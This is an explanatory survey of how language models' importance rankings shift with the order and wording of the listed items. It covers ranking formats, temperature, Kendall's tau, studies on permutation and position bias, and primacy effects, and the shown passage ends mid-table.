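# Order and framing sensitivity when language models rank items by importance

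## How language models rank by importance and how rankings are compared

A large language model is a program that responds to a prompt by writing text piece by piece, computing at each step how likely each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Users ask them for facts and drafts, and also to judge what matters most, such as which story should lead the news, which patient should see a doctor first, or which aid request should be funded.

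A language model's ranking depends partly on things unrelated to importance. The model can rank the same items differently when the user lists them in another order, which is called order sensitivity. It can also rank them differently when the wording changes but the facts don't, which is called framing sensitivity. Many experiments on these effects use related tasks, such as sorting search results by relevance, so applying their results to importance rankings requires some caution.

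In the running example, a user asks a model to rank five invented news events by importance: a dam failure, an election, a vaccine approval, a bank collapse and a species' extinction.

### Three ways to get a ranking

In pointwise rating, the model scores each event alone. To rank five events, the user sends five prompts and sorts the five scores. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) provides a prompt template that works with any criterion. For importance, the model has to finish the sentence "On a scale from 0 to 10, the importance of the dam failure is", and the software accepts only a whole number from 0 to 10. Ties are common on such a scale, and Stoehr and colleagues broke them by comparing how strongly the model had favoured that number for each tied item.

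Calibration is a bigger problem. If a model gives the dam failure an 8 and the election a 7 in separate prompts, those scores form a ranking only if it used the scale the same way both times. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (Qin et al., 2023) argues that such calibration is very hard to achieve and unnecessary, since a ranking needs only the relative order.

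Pairwise comparison obtains that relative order directly. Each prompt contains two events, the model names the more important one, and a program combines the answers, for instance by counting wins. Five events make ten pairs, or twenty prompts if the user asks about each pair in both orders. The answers can be inconsistent. If a model puts the dam failure above the election, the election above the bank collapse, and the bank collapse above the dam failure, no ranking agrees with all three answers. Stoehr and colleagues also found that their models tended to give whichever answer word was most frequent in their training text, regardless of the question. They corrected for this by subtracting each word's average score across all the prompts.

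The number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 499,500 for a thousand stories. *ListK* (2026), which presents a system for sorting document collections with language models, describes a competing system called LOTUS that uses pairwise prompts inside quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm. Quicksort skips most comparisons by inferring their results. If A beats B and B beats C, it ranks A above C without comparing them. That inference fails when the model's answers are circular, and the final ranking then depends on which pairs the algorithm compared.

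Listwise ranking puts all the items into one prompt. The usual version in document search, which *Beyond Reproducibility* (2025) reproduces, numbers the passages and asks for only the numbers, in ranked order. For the five events, the output could be "1, 4, 2, 3, 5". This takes little computation, because one short answer orders many pairs at once. *ListK* argues that general-purpose models do this poorly because their training does not aim at ranking. Stoehr and colleagues had their models build the list one item at a time, choosing the top item, removing it from the options and choosing again. They shuffled the options and repeated the procedure several times, because an option's place in the prompt can affect the choice.

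| Format | What the model sees | Output | Prompts for 5 events | Prompts for 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise rating | One event | A score | 5 | 1,000 |
| Pairwise comparison | Two events | The more important one | 10, or 20 in both orders | 499,500, or 999,000 in both orders |
| Listwise ranking | All events | The full ranked list | 1 | 1, if the list fits |

### Temperature

The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, because the model normally draws each next word (strictly, each token, a word or a fragment of one) at random, in proportion to its probability. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If the model assigns raw scores z to the possible tokens, the probability of token i at temperature T is

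p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose a model picks the dam failure over the election 60% of the time at temperature 1. The share rises to 69% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 55% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the model should pick the dam failure every time.

Experimenters like temperature 0 because it makes results easier to repeat, but it also makes a 60% preference look identical to a 99% preference. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, repeats a similar warning from Miller. In a true/false test case, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 tripled the variance of the estimate, from 1/12 to 1/4, and raised its expected value from 2/3 to 3/4.

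Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee identical answers. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) reports that accuracy on a set of college mathematics questions varied over 20 runs with the temperature at 0, a fixed random seed and the same hardware and inputs. According to *GYROval*, the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one large model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The variation came from how processors group incoming requests into batches, and it disappeared when the company used software whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch.

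*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, attributes the remaining variation to the few items where a model's top two options are nearly tied. Adjacent items in an importance ranking may often be nearly tied too. *M-GATE* also notes that some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do not accept temperature 0. For those models, an experimenter has to run the prompt several times and average the results.

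### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same items by going through every pair and checking whether both rankings put it in the same order. With C pairs in agreement and D in disagreement,

tau = (C − D) / (C + D).

Identical rankings score 1 and a full reversal scores −1. Unrelated rankings average 0.

Suppose a model ranks five events in this order: dam failure, election, vaccine approval, bank collapse, extinction. After the user changes the prompt, the dam failure drops from first place to last and the other four keep their order. Of the ten pairs, the four that include the dam failure are reversed and the other six are not, so tau is (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2. If instead only two neighbours swap, such as the vaccine approval and the bank collapse, one pair is reversed and tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8.

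Swapping the first and second items lowers tau as much as swapping the fourth and fifth, so tau does not suit an editor with room for one lead story. *Public Service Algorithm* (Mel and Noir, 2025) therefore looks only at the top of the ranking. European public-service editors and eight models rated 30 news articles on criteria such as in-depth analysis and cross-border relevance. One of the study's measures is the share of a model's top five articles that were also in the editors' top five.

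Tau is also coarse for short lists. Five events have 120 possible orders, and 49 of them agree with any given order at 0.2 or better. A single tau of 0.2 on five items could easily be luck, so an experiment needs many lists or many runs. Pointwise scores can produce ties, which count as neither agreement nor disagreement, and statisticians use adjusted versions of tau to handle them.

### Importance has no answer key

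No one has a correct answer for whether a dam failure is more important than an election, and "important" leaves open to whom and over what period. Sorting numbers is easier to check, since anyone can see the mistake if a model puts 1,000 before 10 when sorting from small to large. Stoehr and colleagues worked with lists of this checkable kind, including 69 tasks such as ordering countries by size. Even search relevance is easier to judge than importance, because the prompt contains a query and a passage either helps with it or doesn't.

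In *How to Discern Important Urgent News?*, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo score the importance and urgency of news articles on a single scale from 1 to 5, at temperature 0 and with output limited to one token. A 5 means the news is highly important and urgent, a 2 means it is neither, and a 1 means the text is not news. Because the scale combines importance and urgency, it has no score for news that is important but not urgent, as a species' extinction may be.

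The scores look sensible overall, but individual ones are debatable. Deaths in a crowd crush in Guinea got a 5, and a golfer's patriotic haircut got a 2. The Queen's first visit to a Second World War concentration camp also got a 5, while data pointing towards the existence of the Higgs boson got a 4. A physicist might dispute the Higgs score but could not prove it wrong. Vasilyev and Bohannon also had two smaller models sort the same news into urgent and not urgent. These models agreed only loosely with GPT-3.5-Turbo, with tau between 0.20 and 0.26 across four news collections.

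People disagree too much about importance to provide a firm standard for judging model rankings. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (Hagar, Silver and colleagues, 2025) tested five OpenAI models, including GPT-5, on leads about the use of AI in newsrooms. Three of the researchers, who know that beat, rated 75 leads for newsworthiness from 1 to 5. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.034 to 0.290. The scores that Mel and Noir's editors gave a single article spread over about two points on average, even though the editors had written definitions of each criterion.

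The models' scores correlated with the researchers' mean rating at roughly 0.23 to 0.52. Most models scored the large majority of leads within one point of that mean, but this is a lenient test on a five-point scale, because a program that always answered 3 would be within a point of every 2, 3 and 4. Hagar and colleagues ran the o3 model on live news for a week, and a working reporter rated 20 of its finds. The reporter's ratings were within a point of the model's less than half the time.

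Nobody can simply mark a changed ranking wrong, but a tester can change something irrelevant and see whether the ranking moves. If a dam failure ranks first when it is listed at the top of the prompt and fourth when it is listed at the bottom, at least one of those rankings is wrong about its importance, and the tester doesn't need to know which. This is why the field relies so heavily on stability under irrelevant changes. A bad ranker can still pass this test, since a program that sorts events alphabetically is perfectly stable. And if two events matter about equally, swapping them does little harm.

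Models also disagree with one another. Agarwal and Ciucă (2025), in *Supernova Event Dataset*, asked models to pick the five most critical events in a long article and rank them by their cascading effects. The prompt suggests judging each event by whether the story would have turned out drastically differently without it. The dataset contains 192 biographies, 200 historical events and 200 news events from Wikipedia, plus 25 accounts of scientific discoveries that Google's Gemini wrote from Nobel Prize records.

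In ranking events from the life of the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, the model Phi-4 put his 1983 Nobel Prize first and omitted his discovery of the Chandrasekhar limit, which Orca 2 and Qwen 2.5 put first. Any two of the three lists have their shared events in the same order, but the lists differ in which events they include. Tau cannot measure that difference because it compares rankings of the same items. For the 2008 financial crisis, two models reversed the order of two events. Phi-4 ranked the failure of the insurer AIG second and the subprime mortgage crisis fifth, while Qwen 2.5 ranked the mortgage crisis first and AIG's failure fourth.

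The evidence only weakly supports Agarwal and Ciucă's interpretation of such differences as the models' "personality". Qwen 2.5, one of the three models compared, assigned the personality labels, and no human checked them. The comparisons also used only one list per model, and a second run of the same model might have produced a different list.

### Stated importance and what summaries keep

A model's importance ratings might be unreliable even if its behaviour follows a consistent sense of what matters. Trienes and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* by measuring importance, which they call salience, in three ways on the same material.

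The behavioural measure is based on what models keep in summaries, on the premise that a model with limited space drops the least important content first. Thirteen models summarised medical trial abstracts, sections of astrophysics and computational linguistics papers, and meeting transcripts, at lengths from 10 to 200 words. For each kind of text, the researchers wrote 10 to 21 questions that a summary might answer, such as what the main treatment in a trial was. They then computed how much of the full answer to each question remained in each summary.

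For the stated measure, each model rated the importance of each question in the list from 1 (leave it out of a summary) to 5 (one of the first things to answer). It did this five times, with the list in a new random order each time. Eighteen experts, including physicians for the medical trials, rated the same questions on the same scale.

The table gives correlations, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The average also includes the other models in the study, and the last column shows a random baseline.

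| Comparison | OLMo | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Average | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated ratings, run against run | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Summaries, run against run | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Stated ratings against summaries | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Stated ratings against experts | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
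| Summaries against experts | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Trienes and colleagues conclude that models have a stable sense of salience but cannot report it when asked. The claim that they cannot report it holds up well. Physicians unanimously rated a trial's statistical results 5, whereas in the paper's example the model's stated rating was 4.0 and its summaries, converted to the same scale, scored them 2.5. The order reverses for a trial's implications and recommendations, which physicians rated 2.0, the model rated 3.6 when asked, and its summaries scored 4.6.

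The summaries' stability score of 0.98 is less impressive than it sounds, because random summaries score 0.92. The scores are averages over dozens of documents, which presumably removes most of the noise. A stricter test is whether two runs keep the same individual claims, and on this test the models' agreement with themselves is about 0.75 to 0.80 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). In the last row of the table, the summaries' agreement with the experts' view is also close to the random baseline, at 0.24 on average compared with 0.22 for random text.

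The weak match with experts should also be judged against how much the experts agree with one another, because a model can hardly match a shared human view closely where one barely exists. The experts correlated with one another at 0.60 on meetings, 0.46 on medical trials, 0.26 on computational linguistics and 0.16 on astrophysics. GPT-4o's stated ratings correlated with the experts' more strongly than that in all four fields, at 0.67, 0.56, 0.46 and 0.44 respectively.

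These findings may not apply to judging which event matters more in the world, because the experts and models judged which content belongs in a summary of a technical text. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the more capable ones gave much more consistent ratings, so current models may do better.

### Order, wording and chance

The researchers shuffled the list of questions between runs, but repeated runs can differ even without a shuffle, so the 0.76 for GPT-4o's stated ratings doesn't show how much of the instability came from the shuffling. Three things can change a ranking while the facts stay fixed, and an experiment has to vary them one at a time.

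The tester first measures the variation from random sampling by sending exactly the same prompt twenty times and computing the average tau between the answers. Next, the tester keeps the wording and changes only the permutation, the order in which the prompt lists the items, as researchers do in shuffling experiments. Suppose identical prompts about the five events give an average tau of 0.9 and shuffled prompts give 0.6 (both numbers are invented). Random sampling accounts for the gap between 1 and 0.9, and item order accounts for the further drop to 0.6.

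To test the effect of wording, the tester keeps the order fixed and rewrites the descriptions or the question, but it is hard to make sure that nothing else changes. When Vasilyev and Bohannon switched their small models' labels from "urgent" and "not urgent" to "important" and "not important", the match with GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores became much weaker. This is not a framing effect, because urgency and importance are different qualities. They report that several rewrites of the GPT prompt made a negligible difference when the definitions of the five scores were kept. Changes in tone are less clear-cut. A tester who rewrites a headline in more emotional language and asks how severe the event is has to be sure that the new words add no facts.

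The three formats differ in how many ways the items can be ordered. In pointwise rating, the model rates one item at a time, so only wording and sampling can change the scores if each prompt starts afresh. A pairwise prompt has two possible orders, and a tester can run both. A listwise prompt has 120 possible orders with five events and more than 3.6 million with ten, so a shuffling experiment can try only a small sample of them unless the list is very short.

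## Permutation sensitivity in list rankings

Permutation sensitivity is order sensitivity in listwise ranking, where one prompt contains the whole list. Someone who asks a model to rank five news events usually lists them in whatever order they came to mind, so any effect of that order on the ranking is accidental.

### The shuffle test

In the shuffle test, the model ranks the list in m random orders, and the tester averages tau over every pair of the resulting rankings, R_1 to R_m:

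S = [2 / (m(m − 1))] × Σ_{s<t} tau(R_s, R_t).

Ten shuffles give 45 pairs of rankings to average, and twenty give 190.

Shuffling reduces agreement by N − S, where S is the average tau across shuffled orders and N is the same average across repeated runs of one unchanged order, which differ only through random sampling. Two rankings order a fraction (1 − tau)/2 of all pairs differently, so a tau of 0.6 means that they disagree about one pair in five.

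Some experiments avoid the noise problem by not sampling text. In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) gave each of three small models a user's history and a list of 25 films or books to rank for that user. They derived the ranking from the probability that the model assigned to each item's marker, so a fixed prompt always gives the same ranking and any change in the ranking must come from the order of the list.

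Across 20 orders of each list, the average tau was between 0.58 and 0.70, depending on the model and the dataset. Rankings from two orders of the same list therefore disagreed on about 15 to 21% of pairs on average. Bito and colleagues also searched for the Kemeny ranking, which is the single ranking with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with all 20 outputs. The best ranking they found contradicted only 10 to 14% of the pairwise orderings in those outputs, so the models' rankings stayed fairly consistent when the lists were shuffled.

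### Instability without position bias

Position bias is narrower than permutation sensitivity: it is the systematic advantage or disadvantage that a position in the list gives to whatever item is there. Bito and colleagues measured it as exposure, the chance that an item listed at position p ends up in the top k of the output. With 25 items and a top five, a ranker without position bias gives every position an exposure of 5/25, or 20%.

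Position bias always causes permutation sensitivity, because moving an item into a favoured position tends to raise its rank. But permutation sensitivity can also occur without position bias. For example, a program could scramble the five news events by a rule that depends on the exact order of the whole prompt, so that the item in each input position ranks first a fifth of the time. No position has an advantage, yet two shuffles of the list produce unrelated rankings, and tau averages about 0.

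One method that Bito and colleagues tested, adapted from a technique called STELLA, estimates how a model's choices depend on position and then corrects for that dependence. Before the correction, the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, put late-listed films in its top five more often than early-listed ones. The correction made exposure more even, but the average tau across orders on the film lists fell from 0.64 to 0.12. Tau was below 0.13 for all three models on both datasets, even though the corrected rankings were the most likely to have a relevant item in the top five.

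A likely reason is that the correction uses only the item the model puts first on each try. That is enough to find a good candidate for the top, but it gives little information about the order of the other 24. This could be acceptable for someone who needs one lead story, but it would not be for someone dividing a budget among 25 requests.

Some measures also fail to distinguish position effects from haphazard flips in a pair's ranking. Bito and colleagues calculate one item's win rate over another for each combination of the regions (head, middle or tail) in which the two items appear, then report the largest rate minus the smallest. With nine combinations and only 20 orders of the list, each combination occurs about twice per pair. If a pair's ranking flips haphazardly, some combinations will show 0% and others 100% by chance, so the measure will be high even if no position has an advantage.

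### How far rankings move

*Found in the Middle* is an early study of where in a list order sensitivity arises. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 randomly ordered lists of 20 passages to rank by relevance to a search query. For each pair of input positions, they counted how often the model ranked the later passage above the earlier one. Because the lists were randomly ordered, a ranker that ignored input order would do this half the time for every pair of positions.

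GPT-3.5 reversed pairs near the middle of the list more often than pairs at either end, and the pattern changed again after the fifteenth passage. GPT-4 reversed pairs near the bottom more often than pairs near the top. It also reversed more pairs overall and came closer to the ideal number, which implies that GPT-3.5 too often left passages in the order it received them. Tang and colleagues plotted these counts relative to each dataset's average, so the plots show where the two models differ but not how large the effect is. They used the counts mainly to motivate a remedy, averaging the rankings from many shuffles.

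Deciding which public projects deserve money is closer to judging importance than ranking items by relevance to a query is. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-2 vote on 24 projects for the city of Zurich, such as bike lanes and bird houses, which competed for 60,000 Swiss francs. In each condition, they ran a model 180 times, with each run representing one voter. Each run chose five projects, and the researchers ranked the projects by total votes. They then repeated the vote with the project list reversed.

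LLaMA-2's two pooled rankings had a tau of −0.2, slightly worse than no agreement. GPT-4's rankings were more consistent. Sampling noise is a poor explanation for LLaMA-2's result, because pooled rankings from the unreversed list agreed at above 0.8 across temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Pooling 180 votes cancels much of the randomness in individual runs, but it doesn't reduce an order effect when all 180 runs see the same order.

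Yang and colleagues expected a primacy effect, in which projects at the top of the list gain votes, but no condition showed a significant correlation between a project's rank and its number on the list. This is weak evidence against an order effect, because with 24 projects a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level. LLaMA-2's was 0.33 on the reversed list. A correlation also detects only a steady trend down the list, so it would miss a bias towards both ends.

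A third condition kept the projects in place and reversed only their ID numbers. This noticeably changed GPT-4's ranking and raised some of its lowest-ranked projects, so labels can affect rankings separately from position. In a shuffle test, each item should therefore keep its label so that only position changes.

Longer lists make the problem worse. In *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Bito, Ren and He (2025) had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, rank 10, 20 or 30 films or books for a user. They compared the rankings from different shuffles of a list, and the rankings from a list and its exact reverse. The table gives the average tau.

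| Items in list | Pairs of items | Films, shuffled | Films, reversed | Books, shuffled | Books, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 435 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

When the model ranked two shuffles of a 10-film list, the rankings ordered 6 or 7 of the 45 pairs differently. With 30 films, they ordered 107 of 435 pairs differently. The output order correlated only weakly with the input order (tau was 0.22 for 10 films and 0.16 for 30), so the model was not simply copying the list back.

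These numbers include sampling noise. The experiment had no planned control for it, but one condition provided an accidental one. In that condition, 10-item film lists alternated between popular and obscure titles, and the researchers left them unshuffled to preserve the pattern. Repeated runs therefore used identical prompts, and their rankings agreed at 0.90. When the researchers reversed lists of this kind, agreement fell to 0.63. By this estimate, noise lowers agreement by 0.10 and order lowers it by another 0.27, at least for short lists of films.

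Changing the order of the input sometimes makes the ranking worse. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRank*, tested a system they had trained to rank 100 passages for a search query. They scored it by nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages are nearer the top of the first ten. Averaged over eight search collections, the score was 0.544 when the passages arrived in the order given by a simple keyword search, 0.516 when they arrived in random order, and 0.482 when the keyword order was reversed.

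That reversal lowered the score by more than 6 points on a 100-point scale. Keyword search alone scored 43.8, so the system lost more than half of its improvement over keyword search. The drop ranged from 1.4 points on a medical collection to 13 on Touché, a collection of arguments.

Part of this drop probably occurs because the keyword order already contains information about relevance. A ranker that leans towards its input order benefits from that information, but when the list is reversed, the same tendency lowers its score. On the two collections with the largest drops, Touché and a set of tweets and news called Signal, the keyword search did about as well as the trained system or better. This explanation doesn't fit every result, since on a collection about Covid the random order beat the original by almost 3 points.

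When a model ranks items by importance, the ResRank result matters most if the input list is already sorted. For example, if aid requests are listed in order of arrival, an order-dependent model can pick up a signal that has nothing to do with need, and the list has no initial keyword-search ranking that would make the error harmless.

### Larger and newer models

GPT-4 was steadier than LLaMA-2 in the Zurich vote, which might suggest that the problem fades as models improve, but size alone does not seem to solve it. The 70-billion-parameter Llama reached a tau of 0.59 on lists of 20 films, while the 3-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.64 on lists of 25. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count roughly measures a model's size.) This does not show that small models are steadier, because the two experiments used different lists and only the larger model's figure includes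 sampling noise.

*Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026) compares Jev and Decisions, two systems that choose among options or score them, on the same candidate films and television programmes in three different orders. Both systems' rankings stayed stable across three repeats of an identical prompt but changed when the candidates were reordered. Jev was generally steadier than Decisions.

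*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) tests Jev again, this time on sorting questions and requests into categories. It covers 30 examples from each of three datasets, with four reorderings of the category list for each example. Jev's answer changed in 20% of the comparisons on one dataset and 5.8% on the other two. A second model, Laya, changed its answer in 62 to 77% of comparisons. For Jev, reordering also moved roughly four times as much probability between categories as repeating the request did. Picking one category is easier than ordering a whole list, so these rates cannot be converted into a tau, but the large gap between the two models shows that order sensitivity varies widely among recent systems.

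*Order Matters* (2025) studies a different kind of order. It rearranges the worked examples that a prompt gives before the question and measures how much accuracy varies. The accuracy of GPT-5 Nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, had a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points across orders. Eleven of the 14 open models in the comparison varied less, including several with fewer than 4 billion parameters.

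None of these experiments tested list ranking on the large flagship models of 2026, so they don't show whether the effect is smaller in those models. They do show that a recently released model can still be sensitive to order. A user who relies on a particular model would have to run the shuffle test on it.

### Why order matters inside the model

The usual explanation starts with attention, which a language model uses to update its internal representation of each token with information from other tokens. In most chatbot models attention is causal, so each token can use information from earlier tokens but not later ones.

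Suppose the prompt lists the dam failure first and the election last. The model computes its representation of the dam failure without any information about the other four events, while its representation of the election can include information about all of them. Reversing the list reverses this difference. The model writes the ranking after the whole list, so it can use every event, but its representations of those events already differ between the two prompts. Nothing in this process makes the model treat the list as unordered, so it would have to learn from its training that the order is irrelevant.

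Models also use the list unevenly. Both Tang and colleagues and Ke and colleagues point to the "lost in the middle" effect, a 2023 finding by Nelson Liu and colleagues that models use information at the beginning and end of a long prompt well but information in the middle poorly. One plausible explanation is that two competing tendencies favour the first and last items over those in the middle. The first items are available to every later token at every layer of the network, so their information spreads widely. The last items are closest to the answer, and many models are built to favour nearby tokens.

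Some evidence supports the causal part of this explanation. *Self-Calibrated Listwise Reranking with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a ranker that encodes each passage separately, so that no passage can affect the representation of another. Reversing or randomising the input order did not significantly reduce its average quality. ResRank also compresses each passage separately, but a second model then reads the compressed passages one after another with causal attention, and order mattered in that system. This contrast suggests that reading the passages together causes the order sensitivity. However, the two systems are different, and stable average quality doesn't prove that the individual rankings stayed the same.

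Causal attention explains why order can matter, but it explains much less well which positions are favoured. Ke and colleagues argue that relevant passages do best near the start because they receive stronger attention there, but they also note that passages near the end benefit from richer context. These effects favour opposite ends of the list. The observations also differ: GPT-3.5's reversals peaked in the middle, GPT-4's increased towards the end, and Llama-3.2-3B favoured late-listed items. The favoured positions seem to depend on the model and the data, so a tester has to measure them.

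### How many orders expose an unstable list

A user with one list to rank would like a quick check, such as running it in two orders and trusting the result if the rankings match. How much does such a check catch?

*Maya a1* (2026) reports results for a simpler task, in which a model picks one option from a list. Some questions were unstable, meaning that the model's answer changed under at least one of the tested orders. Trying two random orders detected 77% of the unstable questions with three options, 56% of those with five and 48% of those with twelve. Trying four orders detected 92% with five options and 82% with twelve.

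Even these figures are too favourable. The researchers tried only three orders of the three-option questions, five of the five-option questions and six of the twelve-option questions. If an answer changes anywhere among three orders, at least two of the three possible pairs will show the change, so a randomly chosen pair will reveal it at least two-thirds of the time. The 77% figure is not far above that minimum. Twelve options have about 479 million possible orders, and some questions that looked stable under six would presumably change under others.

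Finding the unstable questions is still useful, because the base model in the study answered 41.6% of them correctly, compared with 78.6% of the stable ones.

Rankings need a different approach, because a list of 20 items has 190 pairs and almost any shuffle of the input will change how the model orders at least one of them. It is more useful to ask how unstable a given list is compared with others, and whether two input orders are enough to tell. Du (2026), in *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, on 20-item lists from the recommendation datasets MovieLens (1,113 lists of films) and KuaiRec (339 lists of short videos). Each model ranked every list in the same eight input orders, with sampling switched off, and each item kept the same label throughout.

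Du turned every ranking into a set of weights. An item at rank r in the top ten gets a weight proportional to 1/log₂(1 + r), items below the top ten get 0, and the weights sum to 1. For m orders with weight vectors x_1 to x_m and average x̄, the instability score is

V_m = (1/m) Σ_s ‖x_s − x̄‖².

The score is 0 if the top ten never changes. It grows as items move, and changes near the top count most. For two orders, it reduces to V_2 = ¼‖x_1 − x_2‖².

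The probe was V_2 for two fixed orders. Du tested how well it predicted V_4, the instability of the same list across four orders, by correlating the two scores over all the lists. The choice of the four orders mattered a great deal. One version included both of the probe's orders, while another used four orders the probe had not used. The last two columns of the table cover a later step, in which Du averaged the rankings from those four new orders into one.

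| Model and dataset | Probe vs instability, both orders reused | Probe vs instability, fresh orders | Probe vs distance moved by averaging | Probe vs improvement from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, films | 0.703 | 0.104 | 0.426 | 0.025 |
| Qwen, videos | 0.680 | 0.102 | 0.343 | −0.069 |
| Mistral, films | 0.718 | 0.281 | 0.380 | 0.034 |
| Mistral, videos | 0.600 | −0.061 | 0.142 | −0.131 |

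The probe's correlation is 0.600 to 0.718 with reused orders, which makes it look like a good predictor, but only −0.061 to 0.281 with fresh orders. In three of the four cases with fresh orders, the probe is close to useless.

The first set of numbers is high because the probe is partly predicting itself. If the four orders consist of the probe pair A and another pair B, and μ_A and μ_B are the average weight vectors of the two pairs, then

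V_4 = ½V_2(A) + ½V_2(B) + ¼‖μ_A − μ_B‖².

Half of the probe's score is part of the quantity it is supposed to predict. If V_2(A) and V_2(B) were unrelated across lists but varied equally, and we ignored the last term, the probe would not predict the other pair at all, yet its correlation with the total would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. The reused-order results are all near or below this value.

This illustrates the effect of overlap but doesn't prove that overlap explains everything, because the last term can push the correlation up or down. Du makes the same point about the algebra and relies instead on the measured gap, which was between 0.436 and 0.661. A similar gap appeared when the instability score used Kendall's tau in place of the weights, and again on unaltered lists from a recommender system. Subtracting the probe pair's direct contribution from the four-order score did not fix the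 problem, since the other comparisons still involved the probe's two rankings.

Adding more orders to the probe helped only sometimes. Going from two orders to four raised the fresh-order correlation from 0.281 to 0.423 for Mistral on films. For Qwen on films, the gain was 0.040, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither model's probe became useful on videos.

Two orders per list can still be used to assess a model as a whole, because the luck of individual shuffles averages out over a thousand lists and the mean tau between two random orders is a fair estimate of the model's typical sensitivity. But two orders are a poor way to identify which lists are unstable. An editor who has a model rank today's five stories in two orders and gets the same ranking both times has learned little about what a third order would produce. The exact correlations may well differ for larger models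 and for importance rankings, as Du tested one fixed pair of orders on two small models.

The remaining columns concern how to handle an unstable list. The probe modestly predicted how far the average of four fresh rankings would move from the ranking of the original list, but not whether the move was an improvement. An improvement meant dividing the top places more fairly between popular and less popular items, judged against each group's share of the relevant items. By that standard, averaging improved the rankings of films but worsened those of videos for both models.

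An example from Du shows why an instability score that measures only the size of a change cannot show whether the change moves a ranking toward its target or away from it. Suppose popular items hold 55% of the exposure and the target is 65%. One change raises their share to 65%, which meets the target, and another lowers it to 45%, which doubles the error. Both changes are 10 percentage points, so they receive the same score.

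The probe also uses two model calls before it saves any. Du tried using it to choose which 10, 25 or 50% of lists would get four extra orders, with two models and two datasets, for 12 settings in total. In 7 of them, an alternative such as never averaging, always averaging or choosing the lists at random was at least as good on compute, exposure and ranking quality, and better on at least one.

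## Favouring and anchoring on the first-listed item

A shuffle test measures how much a ranking changes with the order of the list, but not which items gain. The first-listed item is usually the one suspected of gaining. Suppose a user lists the dam failure first, opens its description with the death toll, and gets a ranking with the dam failure on top. It may be the most important of the five events, but order could also have put it there, in any of four ways that researchers often conflate under the names primacy and anchoring.

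| Effect | What happens with the five events | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Primacy | Whichever event the user lists first comes top more than a fifth of the time | List each event first equally often and count how often it comes top |
| Copying | The output repeats the input order all the way down | Ignore the first-listed event and compute tau between input and output for the other four |
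| Anchoring across the list | The election's rating changes when a burst water pipe replaces the dam failure in first place | Keep the other four events fixed and change only how grave the first one is |
| Anchoring within one item | The bank collapse gets a higher rating if its description opens with the lost savings than if it opens with the bank's small size | Rate the event alone, with the same facts in a different order |

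A model that copies the input order also ranks the first-listed event at the top, so counting how often that event comes top doesn't distinguish copying from primacy. We can distinguish them by comparing the input and output orders of the other four events. Over many shuffles, the average Kendall's tau between these orders will be about 0 if only the first position matters, and close to 1 if the model is copying the list.

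The test for anchoring across the list needs ratings as well as a ranking. When a burst pipe replaces the dam failure, evidence of anchoring would be a change in the election's score on a fixed scale, or in the order of the four events that stayed. The other events will probably also move up a place, but the loss of a strong competitor is enough to explain that.

### Primacy depends on the quality of the options

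The Zurich voting experiment found no significant primacy, but a study of hiring and paint colours found a great deal of it, as well as recency. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B choose the strongest job candidate from two or three résumés, or the best colour for a child's room. The options in each comparison all came from one of four quality tiers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the résumés, which covered four professions and ranged from outstanding candidates to people with minimal experience. The colours ranged from soft blues to black, burgundy and hot pink.

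Within each tier, the researchers tested only closely matched options, meaning pairs in which neither option consistently won and triples in which each option won in at least one order. They then ran every order. Each option in a pair came first as often as second, so a model that ignored order would pick the first-listed option 50% of the time, even if it strongly preferred one of the two. The table gives the actual percentages at temperature 1 and includes a later check on a larger model, Claude 4 Sonnet.

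| Model and task | Best tier | Second tier | Third tier | Worst tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, colours | 98 | 89 | 31 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 73 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Llama 3 8B, colours | 72 | 86 | 60 | 16 |
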